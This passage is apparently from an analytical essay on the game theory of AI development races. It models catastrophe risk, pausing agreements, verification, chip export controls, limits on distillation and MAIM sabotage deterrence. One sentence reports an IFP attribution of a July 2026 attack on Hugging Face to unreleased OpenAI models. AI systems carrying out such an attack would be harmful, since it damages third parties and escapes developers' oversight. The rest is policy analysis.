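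Real publication falls short of this. A delay before release gives the publisher a head start, developers can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Partial openness may not bring any of the benefit. In the earlier example of free copying, a moderate amount of copying made the frontier advance faster because rivals spent more time level with each other.

### When the shared loss cancels out

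In Gan's model, a developer that slows down makes everyone a little safer. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, describes a race in which holding back makes nobody safer, because the rival deploys its system instead. Two countries can each deploy AGI worth V. It is safe with probability q and otherwise causes a loss of D to both. The leader pays I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

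Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares moving first with being beaten. Moving first is better whenever

(1 − 2S)qV > I,

however large D is.

With V = 100, q = 0.8, I = 10, D = 1,000 and S = 0, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, since each would then get 0, but a country that expects its rival to deploy first if it waits would rather deploy and lose 130 than wait and lose 200. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and the leader is still better off by 70. Tan calls the range of V in which countries deploy at an expected loss the suicide region. When D is 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a larger D widens it. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to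 survive, so a larger D makes striking worse without making waiting worse.

The loss cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever moves, which is not the case if the rival might not deploy at all. Let m be the chance that it does. Waiting is then worth −200m, and deploying is better only if m is above 65 per cent. At D = 10,000, that threshold rises to 96.5 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a country that has some hope that its rival will hold back. This reconciles Tan's result with the game of Abraham and colleagues, in which enough danger makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2026 revision, Tan explains that the countries in their game choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted.

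The loss also stops cancelling if one system is safer than the other. Let q′ be the chance that the rival's system is safe. With S = 0, moving first is better than being beaten by

qV − I + D(q − q′).

In the example with D = 1,000, this is 70 if the two systems are equally safe and 170 if the rival's system is safe with probability 0.7. If the rival's system is safe with probability 0.9, it is −30, so the country should let itself be beaten. The larger the catastrophe, the smaller the safety advantage a rival needs for being beaten to be the better outcome, and at D = 10,000 one percentage point is enough.

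Tan considers only the case in which a country thinks its own system is safer. This belief gives the country an extra reason to hurry, which he calls the saviour premium. He finds the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They can't all have the safest system, but the belief would still make each of them hurry.

Timing also matters, because a rival that is six months behind has six more months for safety work, if it uses them. If each month removes a tenth of the remaining danger, being beaten in six months means an expected loss of about 106, compared with 130 from deploying now. The cancellation therefore applies to a close finish between equally careful rivals who are sure that neither will stop, but it is a poor guide to most of the race.

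Tan also infers that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. But under the same formulas, such a disaster could slow the race if it persuaded one side that its own system is more dangerous than its rival's, or that its rival is now likely to hold back.

### When waiting brings learning

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two countries that choose in each period between deploying a technology and waiting to understand it better. Each country has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. At the top level, it can deploy without danger. At the lower two levels, it can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, and at the middle level it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1. Losing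 the race lowers a country's payoff by e, which is less than 1 and measures the enmity between the two countries.

In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of the draft's examples, the leader is at the middle level, the follower is at the bottom, and e is 0.3. If the strongest version has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both countries wait, and use only the weaker version if the follower draws level. The draft's assumptions imply about a 4 per cent chance that this race ends in disaster. If safety work cuts the strongest version's risk to 16 per cent, both countries deploy their strongest versions immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if safety work cut the strongest version's risk to 6 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster would be about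 6 per cent, still above the original 4.

Developers in Gan's model also respond to better safety by going faster, but this offsets only part of the benefit. If every racing developer raises its safety share to 25 per cent, each also raises its research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to reduce danger without slowing the race. The offsetting effect is stronger in Stafford and colleagues' model because countries there switch all at once from waiting to deploying, while Gan's developers adjust gradually.

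*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a follower's caution depends on enmity and on how capable the follower is. A follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, if enmity is moderate or it is not very capable. If enmity is high and the follower is close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning. The danger then falls when the follower catches up.

### Liability, prize sharing or a common rule

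Making developers liable for the harm they do to others would remove the hazard externality, and sharing the prize equally would remove the contest. If each worked perfectly in Gan's main case, liability would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent, and prize sharing would lower it to 12. When the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, liability does better, with a chance of about 8 per cent compared with 10 under prize sharing. Which works better therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is, but a common rule does better than either in both cases.

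Liability makes the leader in Tan's race more cautious because only the leader pays it, so it doesn't cancel out. In the *Strategic Preemption* version, a liability of 2D makes the leader in a winner-takes-all race as cautious as the two countries would jointly want. The formula in the 2025 version implied that such a race needed no liability, which can't be right.

Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no one to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. They would lose the deposit whether or not a catastrophe followed, so it can be smaller than the liability. In the example with D = 1,000, a deposit of 400 would deter as much as a liability of 2,000.

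In this race, prize sharing works only if the shares are nearly equal. If the follower gets 40 per cent of the value in the same example, the leader expects −162 and the follower −168, so a country that expects to be beaten still deploys. The follower's share must be about 49 per cent for each country's interest to match their joint interest. At exactly half, the follower receives as much as the leader without incurring I, so each country would wait for the other to go first even if the technology were safe. Prize sharing also makes losing less bad, which amounts to lower enmity in the model of Stafford and colleagues. In that model, lower enmity never increases the danger. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a related bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

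A common rule is the most effective measure in Gan's model, but each developer would gain by breaking it. At the pace the rule sets, arriving a month before the others raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.7 per cent. Full liability would reduce this gain only to 2.5 per cent, while sharing the prize equally would reduce it to less than 0.2 per cent. A common rule would therefore be much easier to enforce if the developers also shared the prize.

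## How seeing a rival's progress affects the decision to stop

A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival, so its decision depends partly on whether it can see what the rival does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, then work out how far two developers go before stopping when they can watch each other and when they can't.

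### How far two developers go when each can see the other

In the model, two developers advance at the same speed until they stop, and a developer that stops can never start again. While either is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both developers' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced system. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from the systems they have.

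Suppose that a year of work adds one unit of technology, and that a developer's yearly profit is

exp(at − bu),

where t is its own technology, u is its rival's, a = 0.10 and b = 0.08. A year of its own progress then raises its profit by about 10 per cent, and a year of its rival's lowers it by about 8 per cent. The hazard is 0.02t, or 2 per cent a year at t = 1 and 10 per cent a year at t = 5.

If the rival has already stopped for good, continuing raises the developer's profit at the rate a and puts all its future profit at risk at the rate 0.02t. The developer should therefore continue until 0.02t = 0.10, or t = 5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each developer sees the other's stop immediately, development does not continue past this point in any equilibrium. A developer that stops at t = 5 knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because continuing alone would no longer raise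 the rival's expected profit.

The two would do better to stop much earlier, because when both advance together, each one's profit grows only at the rate a − b, or 2 per cent a year, which equals the hazard at t = 1. The table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent and starting profits of 1 a year.

| Both stop at | Yearly profit of each afterwards | Chance of disaster on the way | Value to each at the start |
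|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 22% | 9.1 |

Racing to 5 leaves both developers worse off than if neither had started. Yet neither can improve matters by stopping alone at 1, because its rival would go on to 5, cutting the stopped developer's profit by 27 per cent and leaving it exposed to nearly all of the danger. Seeing each other's progress keeps the race from going past 5 but doesn't bring it back to 1. The gap between 1 and 5 arises because neither developer counts b, the harm its own progress does to the other. If b were only 0.02, they would jointly prefer to stop at 4 but would still stop at 5.

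In this example both developers stop at the same moment, because the proportional gain from a step doesn't depend on the rival's position. If they compete for market share, the gain does depend on the rival's position, and one developer may stop early while the other continues for a while. The frontier then always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but it may not reach the point where a developer facing a stopped rival would halt. That point is further out in a market where a small lead wins a large share.

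The result also depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Suppose instead that the hazard stays at its latest level after everyone has stopped. With the rival stopped at the same level, a developer at t = 1 values stopping at 8.3 times its current yearly profit and racing indefinitely at 7.9 times, so it stops. At t = 10, the values are 3.3 for stopping and 3.8 for racing, so it keeps racing. A developer that already faces a 20 per cent yearly risk has little expected profit left to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. More danger therefore prolongs the race in this version, whereas it always shortens the race in the main model.

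### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next consider the case where a developer learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Suppose both developers in the example have gone past 5 and the hazard has levelled off at 12 per cent a year. Stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit to each, and racing until disaster strikes is worth 5 times. Stopping alone while the rival races on for ever is worth only 3.3 times.

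A developer that stops first gets something between 3.3 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out and follows. If that takes too long, stopping first is worth less than 5, and racing for ever becomes an equilibrium. This happens when the average delay exceeds

(λ − a + b)/(ra),

where λ is the hazard and r the discount rate. In the example, the limit is 0.10/0.01, or ten years. A shorter delay rules out an endless race, but each developer would still rather stop second, because it can gain ground while the news is on its way.

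When news takes one month to arrive on average, stopping second is worth about 1.5 per cent more than stopping first. But each developer loses about 0.8 per cent for every month that both hold out, so over two months each loses more than it could gain by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news travels fast enough, the race overshoots on average by a distance at most proportional to the delay.

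Delayed news about a rival is therefore a fairly weak reason for an endless race if both developers are known to be rational. In the example, stopping first is still worth 8.5 with a year's delay, well above the 5 from racing on.

### When a rival might never stop

Doubt about the rival does much more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each developer is either rational or a type that never stops, and that neither knows which type it faces. Let p be the chance that the rival is rational. In the same example, even if a rational rival follows immediately, stopping first is better than racing only when

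10p + 3.3(1 − p) > 5,

or when p is above 25 per cent. With an average delay of a year, p must be above about 33 per cent. A developer that gives its rival a 20 per cent chance of being rational won't stop first, however good the monitoring is.

A more dangerous technology needs less trust, because racing on is worth less. Fudenberg and Koh's own example has a hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. A year of progress raises a developer's own profit at a rate of 50 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 per cent. With instant news, stopping first then pays if the rival has about a 5 per cent chance of being rational. With an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

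- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, neither developer will stop first, but both will stop on an agreed date if each expects a rational rival to do the same. Racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first pays, so two rational developers are unlikely to race for ever. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice those at the threshold, the chance of an endless race between two rational developers is at most 25 per cent, and at three times the odds it is at most 11 per cent.

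As detection gets faster, an agreement to stop can become harder to keep before it becomes easier. When both developers have agreed on a date to stop, either can cheat by racing on until it confirms that the other has stopped. This carries a large risk of disaster if confirmation takes years but is much safer if it takes months, which makes cheating more attractive. The table shows what each choice is worth in Fudenberg and Koh's example when the rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational.

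| Average delay | Race for ever | Stop first | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 0.89 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.82 |

With a three-year delay, a developer does better by keeping the agreement than by waiting for confirmation (1.51 against 1.46). With a one-year delay, waiting is better, so the agreement fails. Neither developer gains by stopping first, so both race until disaster. With a three-month delay, a developer gains by stopping first, and a rational rival follows when the news arrives. In this example, better monitoring that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore do harm unless the delay kept falling.

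A developer would behave like the model's "irrational" rival if it thought the danger was tiny or believed it had to win no matter what. Developers disagree a great deal about the risk, so one could realistically doubt whether its rival is "irrational" in this sense.

### When developers can change speed

Real developers can slow down and speed up again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows for this. Each developer can choose any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A developer on the threshold can keep the hazard at zero by pacing, which means advancing at speed g.

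Take a and b as before, a discount rate of 10 per cent, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If two developers pace together, each one's profit grows at g(a − b), or 1 per cent a year. If they race, it grows at 2 per cent but they face the hazard. Racing is jointly better if the hazard is below

(1 − g)(a − b),

which is 1 per cent a year here. Below that level racing is an equilibrium, and the developers can't keep up permanent joint pacing.

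A second cutoff applies to a leader on the safety threshold whose rival always races. By pacing, the leader gives up growth in its own profit of (1 − g)a, or 5 per cent a year, but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above 5 per cent, pacing is the leader's better choice even against such a rival, so pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. If the hazard is between 1 and 5 per cent, both are equilibria.

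In this middle range, the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other. At a hazard of 3 per cent, each developer gets 11.1 if both pace and 9.1 if both race, but one that slows down against a determined racer loses its lead and gains nothing. Pacing holds if each developer expects its rival to pace, and to switch to racing if the developer itself races. Developers give up less by waiting for safety research when it moves faster, so with g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 2 per cent.

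Pacing also becomes harder if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because an existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up. At a hazard of 3 per cent and g = 0.5, two level developers would pause for up to about seven years to let safety catch up, but if it would take longer, they do better by continuing to race. An agreement that would have worked early can therefore fail later, even if the developers' profits and their view of the danger have not changed.

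In another version of the model, developers can hide new capability for a fixed time, the lag, before releasing it. A developer that breaks a pacing agreement can build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival responds. With a one-year lag and g = 0.5, the lead is half a year's progress, and the rival can never close it if both race at full speed afterwards. The table shows the longest lag at which the agreement holds in the example.

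| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 3 months |
| 1.5% | 17 months |
| 3% | 7 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. If profits, hazard and discounting all changed ten times as fast, every lag in the table would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal systems. This would help most where the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

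They assume that a hidden system creates no risk until its release. That assumption looks doubtful after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, attributes to unreleased OpenAI models. If unreleased systems are dangerous, hidden progress adds to the risk as well as making agreements harder to police.

### Which information helps and which harms

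These results favour openness, but information about capabilities can also make developers less careful. In the earlier example of two bitter rivals from *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing both capabilities instead of neither raised the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. In a quarter of cases the teams learn that the lead is large enough to make the race safer, but in the rest they learn that they are close and take bigger risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), cited by Fudenberg and Koh, studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

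Those teams have no agreement to keep, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers have agreed on a pace, so a developer that learns a rival's capability can tell whether the rival has kept to it, and can still respond. Disclosing capabilities is therefore more likely to help once developers have agreed on a pace, and more likely to do harm while they are racing without an agreement.

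Inspectors could also restrict what they disclose. A report that a developer has stayed below an agreed limit would reassure its rivals without revealing exactly how close they are to it or which methods it uses.

Evidence about a rival's intentions may matter more than either. In the example where a developer needs at least a 25 per cent chance that its rival is rational before it will stop first, evidence that raises this chance from 20 to 30 per cent would make a stop possible, while faster detection alone would not. A visible step that sets the rival back, such as handing over chips for inspection, might provide that evidence, because a developer that never meant to stop would have less reason to take it. A speech in favour of pausing is weak evidence because it is easy to give.

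### What verification would cost

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) is a detailed proposal for a verified slowdown. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and move those chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect.

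The hardware would be cheap by industry standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Verification would also add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. These are the project's own estimates for equipment still in development.

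The figure is low partly because auditors need to check only a small sample of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices to tap the network between chips and having developers commit to records in advance. Auditors then use a sealed environment to examine randomly chosen records. If 1 per cent of the records come from a forbidden training run and auditors always recognise such records, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether there are a million records or a billion. Sampling can't find work done on undeclared chips.

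Verification technology isn't ready at scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which covers a single rack of Nvidia chips. Astral Codex Ten expects the full technology to take one to two years. Inspectors could count chips and set up cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). IFP wants the American government to start work now, with test sites, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre, so that a later government has the option of an agreement. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that would co-lead this work, though that budget would also cover other duties.

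The AI Futures Project thinks that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. In the pacing model, such a project gains nothing from secrecy if it advances more slowly than the agreed pace, however late its rivals discover it. But better algorithms would make the hidden chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the low estimate for recent years, the hidden chips could do as much in less than four years as all existing chips can do today. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so in less than two years.

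The decade therefore depends on slowing the discovery of better algorithms, which the plan also tries to do. A commenter on the project's announcement doubted this would work, because the plan asks companies to publish their research and somebody might find a far more efficient method. The commenter wanted to restrict publication instead. Another participant replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, both could secretly use it. A third proposal was to build far fewer data centres and let algorithms improve, in the hope that scarce compute would slow progress by 15 to 30 years.

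The leader may well lose more from openness than it spends on the equipment. The plan calls for companies to reveal how they train their models, and predicts that other companies and countries will catch up as a result. Catching up would then cost a follower very little, and the leader would lose much of the reward for its earlier spending. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these concessions would attract China but make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness about training but objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. Monitoring can show both governments what is happening in a data centre, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

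Chips would keep accumulating during a long slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed after several years, the new race could go much faster than the old one. Under the plan, the two sides would respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built since the agreement. That would be extremely expensive, and each side would need confidence that the other would go through with it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

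Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. Such reliance could raise the value of stopping alone. In the stopping example, with a yearly hazard of 12 per cent, stopping alone was worth 3.3 to a developer whose rival kept racing at full speed. If the rival could go only half as fast without the leader's discoveries, the yearly hazard and the yearly loss of profit would both halve. Stopping alone would then be worth 5, as much as racing for ever, even if the rival were certain never to stop.

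## Raising a rival's costs through export controls, access limits and sabotage

A competitor can also answer an advance by making the rival's next one more expensive, and a leader can use the same tactic to protect its lead. In the earlier example, a leader pays 10 for a lead that a follower can cancel for 4, a cost-exchange ratio of 2.5. If the leader spends 1 more on obstructing the follower and doubles the follower's cost to 8, the ratio falls to 11/8, or about 1.4.

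A lower ratio isn't enough to make obstruction worthwhile. Spending 5 to add 3 to the follower's bill also lowers the ratio, to 15/7 or about 2.1, but if the follower pays the extra 3 and still arrives on time, the leader has spent 5 for no gain. Schelling's *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967) starts from a similar doubt raised by the economist Frederic Scherer, who could not see the logic of weighing a country's own costs against its enemy's. One answer is that the enemy's costs matter when they change what the enemy does. A rival becomes less dangerous if it pays for extra air defences by building fewer missiles, but not if it pays by lowering its citizens' living standards.

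### Bombers and Soviet air defences

Andrew Marshall set out the thinking behind cost-imposing strategy in a secret 1972 RAND study. According to Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, Marshall saw an endless competition in which both superpowers had limited resources. He therefore thought American planners should ask, before buying a weapon, what strategy would give them an advantage in that area, and try to reach their goals for less than the Soviet Union spent to reach its own. The study's summary, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), also urges the United States to clarify its national goals.

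*Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) defines cost imposition as peacetime choices of weapons, bases and tactics that draw a rival into a competition where it suffers more than the side that started it. The usual example is the American bomber force. To guard its 12,000-mile border, the Soviet Union responded with more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, at least 15 types of aircraft and tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns. In January 1966, Robert McNamara cited the cost to the Soviet Union as a partial reason for buying bombers, so the effect was at least partly deliberate.

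The cost estimates make the strategy look less effective than the story suggests. One estimate put Soviet spending on surface-to-air missiles at $120 billion, while Ekman calculates that the American bombers and their tankers cost about $128 billion to buy. If the bombers and tankers are the advance, they cost about 1.07 times as much as the response, which slightly favours the Soviet side. Both totals are incomplete, since the first leaves out aircraft, radars and guns, and the second leaves out crews, bases and upgrades. They also don't show how much Soviet spending each additional bomber caused, which is what the strategy depends on.

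Some of the Soviet spending would have happened without the bombers. The air defence command was a powerful service with its own interests, and Marshall himself thought that the memory of the German invasion predisposed Moscow to spend heavily on air defence. That made air defence an attractive target for the strategy, but it also makes the effect hard to measure. If the Soviet Union would have spent half of the $120 billion anyway, the bombers imposed only $60 billion. Ekman calls the case a qualified success and complains that histories of cost imposition record mostly successes, often ones that historians identified afterwards. HMS *Dreadnought*, another common example, also led Britain to retire 150 of its own ships, and at least one assessment found that Britain and Germany devoted equivalent resources to naval modernisation.

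The larger claim that American spending bankrupted the Soviet Union is weaker still. Ekman thinks the strategy probably contributed something to the collapse. But Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Star Wars Didn't Matter* (2013) quotes archival research that found that Soviet leaders ranked the cost of the arms race very low among their concerns at the time of the 1986 Reykjavik summit. They worried more about the danger of a continuing nuclear build-up. Arms Control Wonk's *Lies, damn lies and statistics* (2004) calls the bankruptcy story a persistent myth. Frank Carlucci, the US defense secretary who inherited the strategy from Caspar Weinberger, also denied that it aimed to bankrupt the Soviet Union.

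Weinberger made competitive strategies a major theme at the Pentagon in 1986, but the programme had practically stopped by January 1989. Ekman quotes Andre's judgment that it never produced a decision directly related to the long-term competition. The Cold War record therefore supports the idea that a rival can be drawn into expensive responses, but gives little reason to think that a government can predict those responses well enough to plan them.

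### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its policy has changed often. In April 2025 the government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, and the US government was to take a quarter of the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026).

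The cost to the seller depends on whether anyone else wants the chip. Nvidia had built the H20 for the Chinese market, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders of the chip in the quarter when the ban began. Blocking a sale costs the seller much less when the chip is in general demand. If Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make, it loses $20,000 in profit if the chip goes unsold, but nothing if an American customer buys it at the same price. The January rule requires exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient and that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). While chips are scarce, the Chinese buyer bears nearly all of the cost of each additional blocked sale, though the American seller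 would bear much more of it in a glut.

A restriction's cost to a follower depends on the cheapest way around it. Suppose the follower spends 4 units to catch up, half of them on compute.

| Price of compute, compared with open purchase | Follower's total cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 6 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 10 | 1.0 |

If Chinese-made chips cost 1.5 times as much for the same work and smuggled ones cost twice as much, the follower buys Chinese chips, and a crackdown on smuggling doesn't affect its costs. But if Chinese factories can't make enough chips, the follower buys smuggled ones to cover the shortfall, and the crackdown raises its costs.

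Smuggling has probably been substantial. Public estimates for 2024 alone ran from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, a range too wide to show much about the effect of enforcement. Chinese companies that could not buy leading Nvidia chips could also legally rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. On 17 November 2026, Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that Washington had tightened its controls on access through overseas data centres.

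China has replaced American chips with its own to a greater extent than the American rules alone required. When the United States approved H200 exports in January, Chinese officials reportedly told some companies that they could buy the chips only in special circumstances, such as university research. The officials had also asked companies to pause purchases while the government considered requiring them to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Slow American licensing may also have limited shipments. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people familiar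 with the matter, reports that Kessler later pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Beijing's reluctance makes sense if it expects another ban. If relying on Chinese chips costs 20 units more than importing, but a sudden ban would cost an unprepared industry 100, Chinese chips are the better choice when the chance of a ban is above 20 per cent. After the reversals of 2025, a Chinese planner could easily put the chance higher. Relaxing the controls therefore doesn't restore China's earlier dependence, and the money that Chinese companies spend on domestic chips helps Chinese chipmakers improve. This could eventually make the controls useless, but only if Chinese chips improve faster than American ones.

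The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months. A developer with the leader's methods but a tenth of its compute could match the leader's model only once the compute needed had fallen tenfold. That would take a year if the requirement fell tenfold a year, and 25 months if it fell threefold a year. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by only about four to eight months, depending on the test. Chinese developers seem to have made up for much of their chip shortage in other ways, including distillation. The controls can't have delayed them by more than this lag, unless they would have taken the lead with unlimited chips. The controls may have done more to limit their ability to serve customers, which model scores don't measure. Some of the shortage would have existed without controls, because the American companies have more money.

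In Tullock's contest with r = 1 and equal costs at the start, controls that triple the follower's costs slow both sides. The leader gains more in expected profit than the follower loses, because the two together spend less on competing. But if the leader's costs are a third of the follower's and the follower raises them to match its own, the follower's effort rises by a third. Obstruction therefore reduces the obstructor's own effort when it starts level or ahead, but can increase it when it starts behind.

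The contest leaves out the period before controls take effect. A buyer that expects a ban in six months has a reason to stock up and start its largest training runs now. The threat of a control can therefore speed up the target for a while, even if the control itself slows it down later.

### Limits on access to models

A developer can restrict access to its own models without government help by checking who its customers are, limiting their usage or closing suspicious accounts. To stop distillation, it has to distinguish a rival's copying from the ordinary work of a great many customers. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest customer could easily reach.

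Much of the cost of enforcement comes from blocking honest customers by mistake. Suppose that a developer has a million accounts and that 1,000 of them belong to a distillation campaign. A check that catches 90 per cent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest ones closes 900 campaign accounts and 9,990 honest ones. If each wrongly blocked customer costs the developer $50, removing one campaign account costs about $555. A rival that can replace the account for $20 pays far less. If the check wrongly blocked only one honest customer in 10,000, the developer's cost would fall to less than $6, and the rival would pay more. Because the comparison depends so heavily on this error rate, no general claim about whether enforcement is cheaper than evasion can be right.

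Even a favourable cost comparison helps the developer little if the rival can afford to pay. Making the 100 billion tokens in the earlier estimate ten times as expensive would add $13.5 million to the rival's bill, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Access limits matter much more if they cut off most of the output. If losing access forces a follower to repeat half of the leader's experiments instead of a fifth, the ratio in the earlier example falls from 5.6 to 2.4. A developer should therefore judge its limits by how much useful output a rival can still get, since the price per account hardly matters.

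One company's access limits also do little if its competitors don't apply similar ones. A rival blocked from the best model can turn to the second best, which may be only weeks behind. A company that enforces its limits strictly loses some honest customers to its competitors, who also benefit if the rival is slowed. Each company therefore has a reason to leave enforcement to the others, much as it has a reason to leave caution to them.

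Access limits can slow the frontier or speed it up. In the earlier model of step-by-step innovation, if copying is very easy, making it harder speeds up the frontier, but ending free copying altogether slows it again. The follower does more of its own research at each stage, even though blocking distillation delays its arrival.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government could go further and threaten to disable a rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy, with options from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that the threat of it already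 deters AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a regime may be the default, and adds that the threat alone could deter states from provocative projects.

The threat has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose that a successful bid is worth 100 to the state that makes it, and that a failed one costs it 20. If its rivals stop the bid with probability s, the bid is worth

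100(1 − s) − 20s,

which is positive unless s is above 83 per cent. To stop it, the rivals must notice the project in time, be willing to attack and succeed. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance, s is only 73 per cent, and the bid still pays. Each would need a chance of about 94 per cent.

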